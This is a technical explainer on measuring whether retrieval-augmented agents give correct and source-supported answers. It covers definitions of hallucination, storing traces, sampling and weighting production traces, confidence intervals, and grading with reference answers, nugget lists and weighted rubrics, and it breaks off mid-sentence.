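# Measuring whether retrieval-augmented agents are correct and stay within their sources

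## What it means for an answer to be correct and to be supported

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search program finds documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its input. A retrieval-augmented agent can also write its own queries, search again when the results are poor, and use other tools, such as a customer database, before it answers. Companies use these agents where a model's general training is too old or too vague, for instance to answer questions about their own products and rules.

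An answer can be false, and it can contain statements that are not in the retrieved documents. People often call both faults "hallucination", but an answer can have either one without the other, and an evaluator needs different evidence to find each.

### From a question to a trace

An online shop might use an agent to answer customers' questions. A customer asks how long they have to return a pair of shoes. The agent turns the question into a search query, such as "return period shoes". A search program compares the query with passages from the shop's help pages and picks the closest matches. The software around the model then pastes these passages into the model's prompt next to the question. One of them, from the returns page, reads "30 days". The model then writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

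*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as drawing each token y_t from a probability distribution p(y_t | y_<t, x, r), where x is the question, r is the retrieved passages and y_<t is the tokens already written. The formula doesn't require the model to take its words from r. The distribution also reflects what the model learned in training, so a sentence in the reply may come from the retrieved passages, from training or from both.

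The trace is the stored record of one such run: the customer's request, the searches, the retrieved passages, any tool results, the intermediate text and the final answer. If the agent looked up the customer's order, the trace also contains the delivery date. The trace should hold the text of the passages, not only links to them, because a linked page may change before someone checks it.

### Truth and support come apart

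An answer is correct when it is true and adequately answers the question, judged against the world or the best available authority. For a question about a shop's returns policy, that authority is the shop. A claim is one factual assertion small enough to judge on its own. It is supported when the retrieved documents state or entail it, whether or not it is true. An answer is grounded when all its factual claims are supported. An answer can therefore be both correct and grounded, correct but not grounded, grounded but not correct, or neither.

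| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The agent answers "30 days", as on the page, and the shop's rule is 30 days. | The agent answers "30 days", as on the page, but the shop has since cut the period to 14 days and nobody has updated the page. |
| **Unsupported** | The agent adds that every branch of the shop accepts returns. This is true, but the model learned it in training and no retrieved passage mentions it. | The agent answers "60 days", which matches neither the page nor the shop's rule. |

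The cells call for different repairs. Somebody has to rewrite the outdated page, and changing the model won't help. The answer "60 days" is a model error. An evaluator can detect it from the trace alone, whereas detecting the outdated page takes somebody who knows the current policy. An answer can also be true and supported but inadequate, as when the agent tells a customer who wants to return shoes that electronics may be returned within 14 days. None of the cells shows reliance, which is whether the page caused the agent to write "30 days". Establishing that takes experiments on the documents.

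How claims divide between true and false, and between supported and unsupported, depends heavily on the system. Fadeeva and colleagues had small language models answer 76 questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages, split the answers into claims, and labelled each claim for truth and for support. For Meta's Llama 3B Instruct, 91.0% of the claims were true but 62.6% were unsupported, so at least 53.6% were both true and unsupported. This figure is extreme because the prompt told the models to draw equally on the passages and on their own knowledge. Still, it shows that an evaluator who counts unsupported claims as errors can badly misjudge a system's accuracy. Audits of deployed systems have also found that accuracy and support can be unrelated.

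Researchers disagree about the lower-left cell. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that a true statement from outside the passages should not count as a hallucination, and that in fact-checking a RAG system, false claims matter more than unsupported ones. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) similarly thought that some accurate background knowledge could improve a summary (*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*). But *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that most researchers treat such additions with caution because nobody can verify them from the source. The cautious view has some force for the shop. It is true that every branch accepts returns, but a customer who reads this cannot confirm it on the page the agent retrieved, and neither can an automatic checker. Both would need outside evidence to distinguish it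 from an invented claim.

### Contradicting the documents and adding to them

A claim can be unsupported because it contradicts the page, as "60 days" does, or because it adds something the page neither confirms nor denies, as the remark about branches does. If a claim contradicts the document, one of the two must be wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example where the document is wrong, in which the context dates Google's founding to 2001 and the response correctly gives 1998. A claim that only adds to the document may be true or false.

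Additions seem to be much more common than contradictions, which made up less than 5% of the claims that Fadeeva and colleagues labelled. How often additions are false varies widely. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues had people check one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by the models of the time and found that over 90% of the added material was wrong. In the Llama data above, at least 85% of the unsupported claims were true. The tasks and units differ, so the gap does not measure progress between 2020 and 2025, but it does show that the share of unsupported claims that are false is not fixed.

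The two kinds are usually called intrinsic hallucination (contradiction) and extrinsic hallucination (addition). Maynez and colleagues helped establish these terms but used them slightly differently, defining an intrinsic hallucination as one that misuses material in the document. In one of their examples, a summary calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", when the article mentions Khan and the mayoralty but does not confirm that he had held the office. Under this definition, a summary can contain an intrinsic hallucination without contradicting the article. The survey by Ji and colleagues gives the now common definitions, in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output cannot be verified from it.

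The definitions changed again in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta that shares an author, Ziwei Ji, with the survey. It defines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data, and intrinsic hallucination as content that contradicts the input or is not supported by it. The agent's remark about branches is extrinsic under the survey's definition but can be intrinsic under this one. The benchmark also does not count an outdated answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the training data. Its example is a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games.

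The other terms are used only a little more consistently. "Faithfulness" nearly always means agreement with the source. "Factuality" usually means agreement with the world, but Ji and colleagues point to work that treats the source itself as fact, which makes the two words synonyms. "Attribution" is defined more carefully. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement s meets it with respect to a source P if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". They deliberately did not require s to be true, so "you have 30 days" passes if the returns page says so, even if the page is out of date.

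A reader therefore has to look up each definition before comparing numbers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that comparing results across benchmarks partly means comparing definitions.

### Which text counts as the source

Even with a fixed definition, the label depends on what the evaluator checks the claim against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate this with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might count that as a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues conclude that every evaluation should state its reference (the body of information that settles what is true) and its rule for handling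 conflicts within that information.

For the shop's agent there are at least four candidates for the source:

- **The passage in the prompt.** Suppose the customer's shoes were in a sale and the agent answers "30 days". The passage reads "30 days" without qualification, so the claim is supported.
- **The whole page.** Further down, outside the retrieved passage, the page limits sale items to 14 days. The same claim now contradicts the source.
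- **Every page the answer cites.** If the answer cites the returns page and the delivery page, a claim passes when either of them supports it.
- **The page attached to the sentence.** If the agent attached the delivery page to the sentence about 30 days, the claim fails, although the right page is cited one line below.

The choice of standard should depend on the purpose. The passage in the prompt is the fair standard for judging how well the model reads, because the model never received the rest of the page. The whole page is a better standard for judging the full system, including search. The attached page matters when customers see the links and may click on them. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) told their annotators to ignore wrong citation numbers because users would never see them.

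Evaluators also need a rule for conflicting sources. If the agent retrieves an old page with 30 days and a new one with 14, a document supports either answer. Chen and colleagues asked annotators to weigh the recency and authority of conflicting articles. The customer's message can also conflict with the documents, as in "I know you allow 60 days, so where do I send them?" An evaluator who accepts the whole prompt as the source will find support there for a 60-day answer.

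### How much text one label covers

Labels may apply to a whole answer, a sentence or a claim, and the choice greatly changes the results. Chen and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg. The context supports the dates in the first sentence and the "turning point" in the last. It also supports the location in the middle sentence, but not that sentence's figure of over 50,000 casualties. Their rule gives the whole answer the strictest label of any of its sentences, so this answer is unfaithful. The supported share is therefore zero of one answer, two of three sentences or, if the middle sentence is split into two claims, three of four claims.

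The more claims an answer makes, the less likely it is that all of them are supported. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, and the claims are independent, then an answer with ten claims is fully grounded with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The Llama answers in the study by Fadeeva and colleagues contained about 23 claims each. In practice claims are not independent, since errors tend to cluster, but a rate per claim is still not comparable to a rate per answer.

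Small units also create a problem, because fragments lose their context. Suppose a page allows 30 days to return shoes and 14 to return electronics, and the agent answers a question about shoes with just "14 days". Those words are on the page, but the claim they express, that the customer has 14 days to return shoes, contradicts it. Rashkin and colleagues therefore judge the full statement that a sentence conveys in its conversation, so "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The rewriting must also preserve any hedges. Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is likely true" as the same claim as "X is true".

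### Arithmetic, common knowledge and inference

Suppose the tool result in the trace shows that the shoes arrived on 3 May, and the agent tells the customer to send them back by 2 June. No document contains that date, but the claim is supported because the date follows from the delivery date and the 30 days. Under the guidelines of Chen and colleagues, annotators likewise accept numbers they can derive from the text. Arithmetic often relies on other assumptions. Rashkin and colleagues consider a source that gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader still has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the theatrical editions.

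Common knowledge is harder because people differ in what they know. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) cite an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus wins green jackets and a summary in which he wins Masters Tournaments. Anyone who follows golf will find the summary supported. The paper labels such sentences "Out-Dependent", meaning that the document entails them only when combined with outside knowledge. Of 2,044 labelled sentences from summaries by several models, about 74% were faithful, 15% were unfaithful and 9% were Out-Dependent. An evaluator who counts Out-Dependent sentences as unsupported would report about 24% of the sentences as unsupported, while one who accepts them would report 15%.

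Chen and colleagues use a different rule. Annotators may look up general terms and concepts, but not specific events, dates or persons. An answer that names Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer gets the label "Not Mentioned" if the article gives only his surname. If the article contains a well-known error and the answer repeats it, the answer still counts as supported, as in the example of the outdated returns page.

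Reasonable inference has no clear boundary. Fadeeva and colleagues pair a passage stating that most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days with the claim that this period is the best time to harvest them. The claim is plausible, but the passage does not mention a best time. AlignScore, an automatic checker that scores support from 0 to 1, gave it 0.61. The same problem could cost the shop money. If the page reads "returns within 30 days" and the agent promises a refund within 30 days, the agent has assumed that the shop pays money back instead of issuing store credit. Entailment is the right standard for a promise like that, meaning that the claim must be true if the page is true. For doubtful cases, a separate label like the one Ding and colleagues use seems better than forcing annotators to guess, since a reader can then recalculate the rate with those cases counted as either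 supported or unsupported.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Once people have labelled some claims, an evaluator can test a checker, a program (usually another language model) that assigns the same labels automatically. Here are invented counts for 200 claims by the shop's agent.

| | Checker: supported | Checker: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: supported** | 152 | 8 | 160 |
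| **People: unsupported** | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | 164 | 36 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of claims people label supported that the checker also labels supported, which here is 152 out of 160, or 95%. Specificity is the share of claims people label unsupported that the checker also labels unsupported, which here is 28 out of 40, or 70%. The checker therefore misses 30% of unsupported claims. Overall agreement is still 90% (180 out of 200) because most of the claims are supported, and the checker is more accurate on those. A checker that labelled every claim supported would reach 80% agreement without catching any unsupported claims.

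Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p_o with p_e, the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept their own overall proportions:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the table, people label 80% of the claims as supported and the checker labels 82% as supported, so p_e = 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.692. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or about 0.68. Kappa is 0 for the useless checker and 1 for perfect agreement.

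Kappa can also measure agreement between two people, and it can rank tasks differently from raw agreement. When pairs of annotators labelled 100 claims for Fadeeva and colleagues, they agreed on truth 87% of the time and on support 78% of the time, but kappa was lower for truth (0.552) than for support (0.586). Nearly all the claims were true, so two people who labelled almost everything "true" would often agree even without reading closely. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 71% for truth and 47% for support.

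Sensitivity, also known as recall, refers to whichever class an author treats as "positive". Many papers on hallucination treat "hallucinated" as the positive class, which swaps sensitivity and specificity and often causes misreading. For example, Ding and colleagues report a "hallucination recall" of 71.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 as a checker, which is its specificity if "supported" is the positive class. They also report a balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, of 82.5%, so the sensitivity must be 2 × 82.5 − 71.0 = 94.0%. GPT-5 passed nearly all the faithful sentences but missed 29% of the unfaithful ones, even after Ding and colleagues removed the Out-Dependent and ambiguous sentences from the test.

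## Choosing which production traces to label

The shop's agent might produce 10,000 traces a week, and people have time to label perhaps 200 of them. If they choose the 200 at random, they can estimate the error rate for the whole week. If they choose the traces that look worst, they will find more mistakes but won't know how common mistakes are. Either way, the traces have to include what the agent read.

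### What to store

Besides the exact passages from the prompt and the tool results, each trace should include the date, because an answer of "30 days" may have been right in March and wrong in April. It should also include the version of each document, to help whoever has to fix a fault, and the model and prompt version. User and conversation IDs should be recorded too, because the statistics depend on which traces come from the same user or conversation.

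Standard logging leaves out much of this by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, advises against capturing instructions, user messages and model outputs by default. Retrieved documents and tool results are optional fields, and each document entry needs only an identifier and a relevance score. Such a log might show that the agent retrieved document 123 with a score of 0.95, but not whether the document gave 30 days or 14 at the time. Recording the model's full input solves this because it includes the retrieved passages.

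Another solution is to archive every version of every page and log which version the agent retrieved. A checksum, a short code computed from the text, can be used to detect changes but not to recover the old text. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compares daily checksums of cited pages to see whether a change in citations could be due to a change in the pages.

The trace should also show whether a search ran, because otherwise somebody labelling the answer could easily blame the model for ignoring documents it never received. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) requested web search on all 2,400 calls to four commercial models, but 177 responses had no citations. Żatuchin also had to repeat an earlier batch of 600 calls that had run without search because the interface did not support it for that model.

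### Why fetching the page later spoils the label

If a trace stores only links, some of the pages may be gone by the time labelling starts. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. Pages that still load but no longer show what the agent retrieved can be worse, because they lead to wrong labels rather than missing ones.

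Zhang (2026) measured this in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, using 6,156 pairs of a claim and a cited page from ExpertQA, a 2023 dataset in which experts had judged whether the evidence supported the claim. In October 2026, 11.0% of the pairs pointed to dead pages and 36.4% failed openly for other reasons, such as the site blocking the request. The remaining 52.6% returned status code 200, which normally means success, but many of those responses were bot checks, error pages or page frames without the article. Only 40.5% of the pairs had a usable page.

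Zhang then took the live pairs whose 2023 passage had supported the claim and asked a language model whether the current page still supported it. When Zhang counted every response with HTTP status 200 as the page, 21.9% of the claims seemed to have lost their support. Excluding unusable responses lowered the figure to 5.8%. The language model's mistakes may explain part of the difference, but 217 of the 274 apparent losses came from responses that Zhang's automatic labels marked as unusable.

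Dropping the pages that fail doesn't fully solve the problem, because the failures are not random. Some ExpertQA answers drew on Google results and others on Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. About 46% of the Google pairs were still checkable, against 33% of the Sphere pairs, so a comparison of the two would partly measure which sites allow automated visits.

For some questions, even a short delay between saving an answer and saving its sources matters. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the AI summaries above Google's search results, captured the cited pages at a different time from the summaries. It had to exclude queries about things like the weather and school closures, because a correct claim could look wrong once the page had changed.

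Tool results raise the same difficulty, since the status of a customer's order may change within hours. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Benjamin Barton describes a similar problem at the monitoring company Datadog, whose agent investigates software failures. The underlying data expires, so the team stores a snapshot of what the agent could have looked up. Early snapshots covered only the data connected to the true cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. The team discarded many of the labels that used these snapshots and rebuilt them with more irrelevant data, which cut the number of labels by 35% and the pass rate by roughly 11%. The shop should therefore keep all the passages the agent retrieved, including those irrelevant to the answer.

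### Personal data

Customers put names, addresses and order numbers into their messages. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the log, so that fewer people can access the content. Labellers can then work from a copy with the personal details removed.

Removing too much personal information from traces makes some claims impossible to label. If the software blanks out every date, nobody can check whether 2 June is the right deadline for returning shoes that arrived on 3 May. Replacing each name with a consistent placeholder and each user's identity with a random code preserves more of the information labelers need. If the shop excludes some traces, such as those that mention a medical condition, it should count them, because the error rate will not cover them.

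### Three ways to draw the sample

The first decision is whether to count prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises a figure in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful output for four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card didn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users because they receive responses.

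In a **simple random sample**, every trace from the period has the same chance of selection. The sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate and can turn up problems nobody thought to look for. It is inefficient for rare failures. If 1% of answers promise the wrong kind of refund, 200 random traces will contain about two of them.

For a **stratified sample**, the shop divides the traces into groups, or strata, such as returns, delivery and product questions, and then draws at random within each. This guarantees enough labels for a small but important group, and it makes the overall estimate more precise if error rates differ between groups.

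A **targeted sample** concentrates on suspected failures, such as traces with a complaint, a retry or a low score from an automatic checker. It is the practical way to collect examples of a rare failure. hamel.dev's *How many examples do I need for an eval?* recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples per type of failure for building an automatic judge, including both passes and failures. To find 50 examples of a failure that occurs in 1% of traces, people would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen traces.

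Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, note that complaints miss the problems users don't report and that a classifier favours the kinds of problems it can already detect. Complaints are a poor way to find unsupported claims, because a customer who reads a plausible false deadline has no reason to complain until the parcel comes back. Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random traces in every batch.

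### How precise a random sample is

Suppose people label 200 random traces and find 20 failures, a rate p of 10%. The usual standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or 2.1 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 5.8% to 14.2%.

This interval relies on a normal approximation that works badly for small samples and for rates near zero. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

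(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

For 20 failures in 200 traces, the observed failure rate is 10%, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. Both ends are higher than those of the normal approximation, which runs from 5.8% to 14.2%, and the upper end is further from 10% than the lower one.

The difference matters most when people find no failures. The usual standard error is then zero, which wrongly implies that the agent never fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random traces would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean traces are still consistent with a rate near 1%, or about 100 bad answers in the shop's week. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n clean traces is 3/n, so showing that fewer than one answer in 1,000 fails takes about 3,000 clean traces.

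### Getting a rate from a targeted sample

Suppose 1,000 of the week's 10,000 traces are flagged for a complaint, a retry or a low checker score. People label a random sample of 100 flagged traces and find 40 failures. They also label 100 of the 9,000 unflagged traces and find 2 failures.

Pooling the labels gives 42 failures in 200, or 21%. That is far too high, because flagged traces make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the week. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives

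0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%.

We can also do the same calculation trace by trace. Each flagged trace had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so it stands for 10 traces, and each unflagged one stands for 90. The estimated number of failures is 40 × 10 + 2 × 90 = 580 out of 10,000. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general formula, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator: (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the labelled traces. Here N is the total number of traces in the population, yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the trace's chance of selection.

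The standard error of the weighted rate is √(0.1² × 0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.9² × 0.02 × 0.98/100), or about 1.35 percentage points. A simple random sample of 200 traces would have a standard error of about 1.65 points at the same rate. It would take a simple random sample of about 300 to match the stratified one. The table shows what other divisions of 200 labels would achieve if the true rates are 40% and 2%.

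| Division of the 200 labels | Flagged | Unflagged | Failures found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 180 | 12 | 1.65 points |
| In proportion to traffic | 20 | 180 | 12 | 1.44 points |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 42 | 1.35 points |
| Smallest standard error | 56 | 144 | 25 | 1.24 points |
| Flagged only | 200 | 0 | 80 | No overall rate |

The equal division is a good compromise here because it finds many failures and still gives a fairly precise rate. The shop would need to know the error rates in advance to find the most precise division, so Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) assume a proportional division in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. Labels from an earlier month could serve as a rough guide to the error rates.

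Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged traces, where people found only two failures. A third would have raised the estimated weekly failure rate by 0.9 percentage points. If they had found none, the failure rate among the 9,000 unflagged traces could still be as high as 3% by the rule of thumb, or 270 bad answers. With so few failures in this group, an interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is only approximate.

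Weighting cannot correct a sample made up only of complaints, because unreported failures had no chance of selection. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) formally states that the weighted estimate is unbiased only if every case that could fail has some chance of selection. The paper meets this condition by mixing ordinary random draws into its targeted ones, which also stops a single unlikely draw from getting an enormous weight. The team must record the selection probabilities when it draws the sample. Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that the team then knows these probabilities by design and doesn't have to estimate them. Kim also uses automatic ratings of the unlabelled items, which can reduce the number of human labels further.

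Instead of dividing traces into two groups, the shop could use importance sampling, which makes a trace more likely to be selected the higher its suspicion score. How much this helps depends on how well the score predicts errors. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on ordinary classifiers. On images of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong 1% of the time, importance sampling within strata had about a ninth of the mean squared error of random sampling when each used 100 labels. On a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted errors poorly, and adding strata corrected this. A shop that doesn't yet know whether its checker's scores predict failures is probably safer with a few broad strata.

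### Claims from one answer are not independent

Suppose people label all five claims in each of 200 answers and find that 100 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported. If the claims are treated as independent, the 10% unsupported rate has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. But when the search returns the wrong page, all five claims in an answer may be unsupported for the same reason, so these 1,000 claims provide less information than 1,000 claims from separate answers would.

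The design effect measures the loss:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of claims per answer and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between answers. If ρ is 0, the claims are effectively independent, and if ρ is 1, all the claims in an answer share a label, so the shop has only 200 observations. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the 1,000 claims give about as much information as 556 independent ones. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect, which raises the standard error to 1.27 points.

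The effect can be much larger. Żatuchin sent each of 120 prompts to four models five times, which gave 20 responses per prompt, and recorded whether each response named an individual professional. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. The effect can also be negligible, as in *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects automatic judges, where allowing for test items from the same source record widened no interval by more than 0.002. The shop should estimate the correlation from its own labels instead of using another study's figure.

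The cluster bootstrap allows for clustering without assuming equal cluster sizes. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) uses it to calculate a 95% interval for the share of planted errors that AI reviewers find in scientific papers, each of which contains several errors. The procedure randomly draws as many whole papers as the original set contains, with replacement, and recalculates the share of errors found. After 5,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The shop would draw whole answers in the same way, each with all its claims. Bowyer and colleagues also tested a formula that adjusts the standard error for clusters, and found that it still gave unreliable intervals in small samples.

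Several turns from one user cause the same problem if the shop draws whole conversations and labels every turn. If it draws turns at random from the week's log, the ordinary formula is valid for that week's error rate, however similar one user's turns are. To predict next month's error rate, when the users will be different, it should treat each user as a cluster. The same distinction applies to shared documents. Ten wrong answers that repeat one outdated page are ten failures for this week's customers, but they are weak evidence of how often pages go out of date.

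Labelling one claim per answer avoids the correlation between claims in the same answer, but it changes what the rate measures. A claim in a ten-claim answer is then half as likely to be selected as one in a five-claim answer, so a per-claim rate needs weights again.

### When to draw a new sample

An error rate describes the system that produced the traces, so a new model, prompt or search program calls for a new sample. *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (hamel.dev, 2025) also recommends a new sample after incidents and surges in complaints, and otherwise suggests reviewing at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks. Between these reviews, it suggests looking at 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly unusual ones. These figures are rules of thumb, and the weekly traces can't be used to estimate an error rate because most are chosen for being unusual.

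A sample of 100 is also too small to detect modest changes. With an error rate near 10%, the difference between two random samples of 100 has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a change would have to be about 8 points or more to be distinguishable from chance. With 200 in each sample, the smallest detectable change is about 6 points. If nothing important has changed, the shop can combine several batches to estimate the error rate more precisely.

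When a document changes, the shop can draw extra traces from those that retrieved it and treat them as a separate stratum. Old support labels remain valid because they compare an answer with the stored passages, but old correctness labels apply only to the date of the answer. For example, if the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, last month's answer of "30 days" was correct when the agent wrote it but can no longer serve as a reference answer.

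Changes in users are harder to notice because nobody at the shop decides on them. Suppose flagged traces rise from 10% to 20% of traffic after a sale. Even if the failure rate stays at 40% for flagged traces and 2% for the rest, the overall rate rises from 5.8% to 9.6%. The shop can update the weights immediately, but it needs new labels to find out whether the failure rates within the groups have changed too.

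A fixed set of stored cases is useful alongside fresh samples. Barton reports that Datadog runs its full set every week and whenever a new model becomes available, and that one such run revealed a regression after a new method had done well on a small subset. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the score cannot come from a change in the questions, but the set will also miss new topics that customers start asking about. With retrieval agents, a new model may also write different search queries, and the passages stored for the old model may not include what those queries would have found.

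## Labelling an answer as correct or incorrect

A sampled trace contains the customer's question and the agent's reply, but not the right answer. Someone has to supply one, or at least judge whether the reply was good enough. Methods for doing this differ in how much expert time they take and in the mistakes they miss.

### Reference answers and direct grading

The shop can ask someone who knows its policies to write a reference answer to each sampled question before seeing the agent's reply. This is slow, but the reference can be reused when a new model answers the same question. Comparing the reply with the reference word for word isn't enough, since "thirty days" and "30 days" are the same answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first looked for a clear match with an accepted answer, then had a language model judge the remaining replies.

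A reference answer can be wrong, out of date, or only one of several good answers. Joren and colleagues mention questions about a name that two people share, where the reference answer is about one person and the retrieved text is about the other. A reply that follows the text is then marked incorrect.

Alternatively, the expert can grade the agent's reply directly. This is quicker for a single batch, but the expert has to grade the next model's replies from scratch. Experts are also inconsistent on borderline cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline diagnosis, they agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. A plausible reply can also sway a grader, so it is safer to look up the policy before reading the reply.

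### Lists of required facts

Long answers are hard to compare with a single reference. Since 2003, assessors at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST, have instead listed the facts, or "nuggets", that a good answer should contain and marked each as "vital" or "okay". They then check which nuggets appear in each answer, however they are worded. For the question about returning shoes, an assessor might mark "30 days from delivery" and "shoes must be unworn" as vital, and "the return label is free" as okay.

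Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how the method worked in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. The main score was

V_strict = (vital nuggets fully present in the answer) / (all vital nuggets).

NIST's assessors took about 2.5 hours per question to write the list by hand, and about an hour to edit a draft by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In both cases, they still had to check every answer against the list.

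GPT-4o could also do the whole job, including the checking. Its scores put the competing systems in nearly the same order as scores from human-edited lists and human checking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.887 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). For rankings on a single question, tau averaged only 0.490, or 0.662 when people edited the lists and GPT-4o only did the checking. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the fully automatic version is inadequate for debugging individual answers, which the shop needs to do when it labels a trace.

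An automatic grader can rank systems correctly and still score them too high or too low. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors had time for only 22 of the 105 questions. People and GPT-4.1 both scored 20 systems on those questions, using the same edited nugget lists. GPT-4.1 gave all 20 systems higher scores than people did, by an average of 9 percentage points. The system that people scored highest received 39% from them and 48% from GPT-4.1. The year before, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors, finding full support for 27% of nuggets compared with their 36%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an automatic grader errs in a particular direction.

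Nugget scores also measure only which facts an answer leaves out. A reply with both vital facts scores 100% even if it promises a refund that the shop doesn't give.

### Weighted rubrics and HealthBench

A rubric can subtract points for such a promise. The best-studied example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 with the help of 262 physicians. Each conversation has its own criteria, written by physicians and worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a medical audit that used HealthBench, quotes two of them. One adds 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and the other subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. The questions in the audit had a median of 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to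 avoid.

The score is the sum of the points for the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the maximum possible total. Suppose the shop assigns 8 points for stating the 30-day period, 4 for mentioning that the shoes must be unworn, and −8 for promising cash when the shop gives store credit. A reply that states the right period and falsely promises cash, but doesn't mention wear, scores (8 − 8)/12 = 0. Scored on the two vital nuggets above, the same reply would have received 50%.

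OpenAI tested how often physicians agree by having them judge whether answers met 34 "consensus criteria", which apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed the 60,896 judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case paired an answer with a criterion, and usually two physicians judged it. They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since they marked 77% of the criteria as met, two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.36.

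Little of this comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in the judgements and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% comes from the particular case and random variation. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the uncertainty was purely medical. This is a reason for the shop to show graders the customer's order as well as the question, although these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

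OpenAI measured its automatic grader, GPT-4.1, with macro-F1. For each label, "met" and "not met", F1 is

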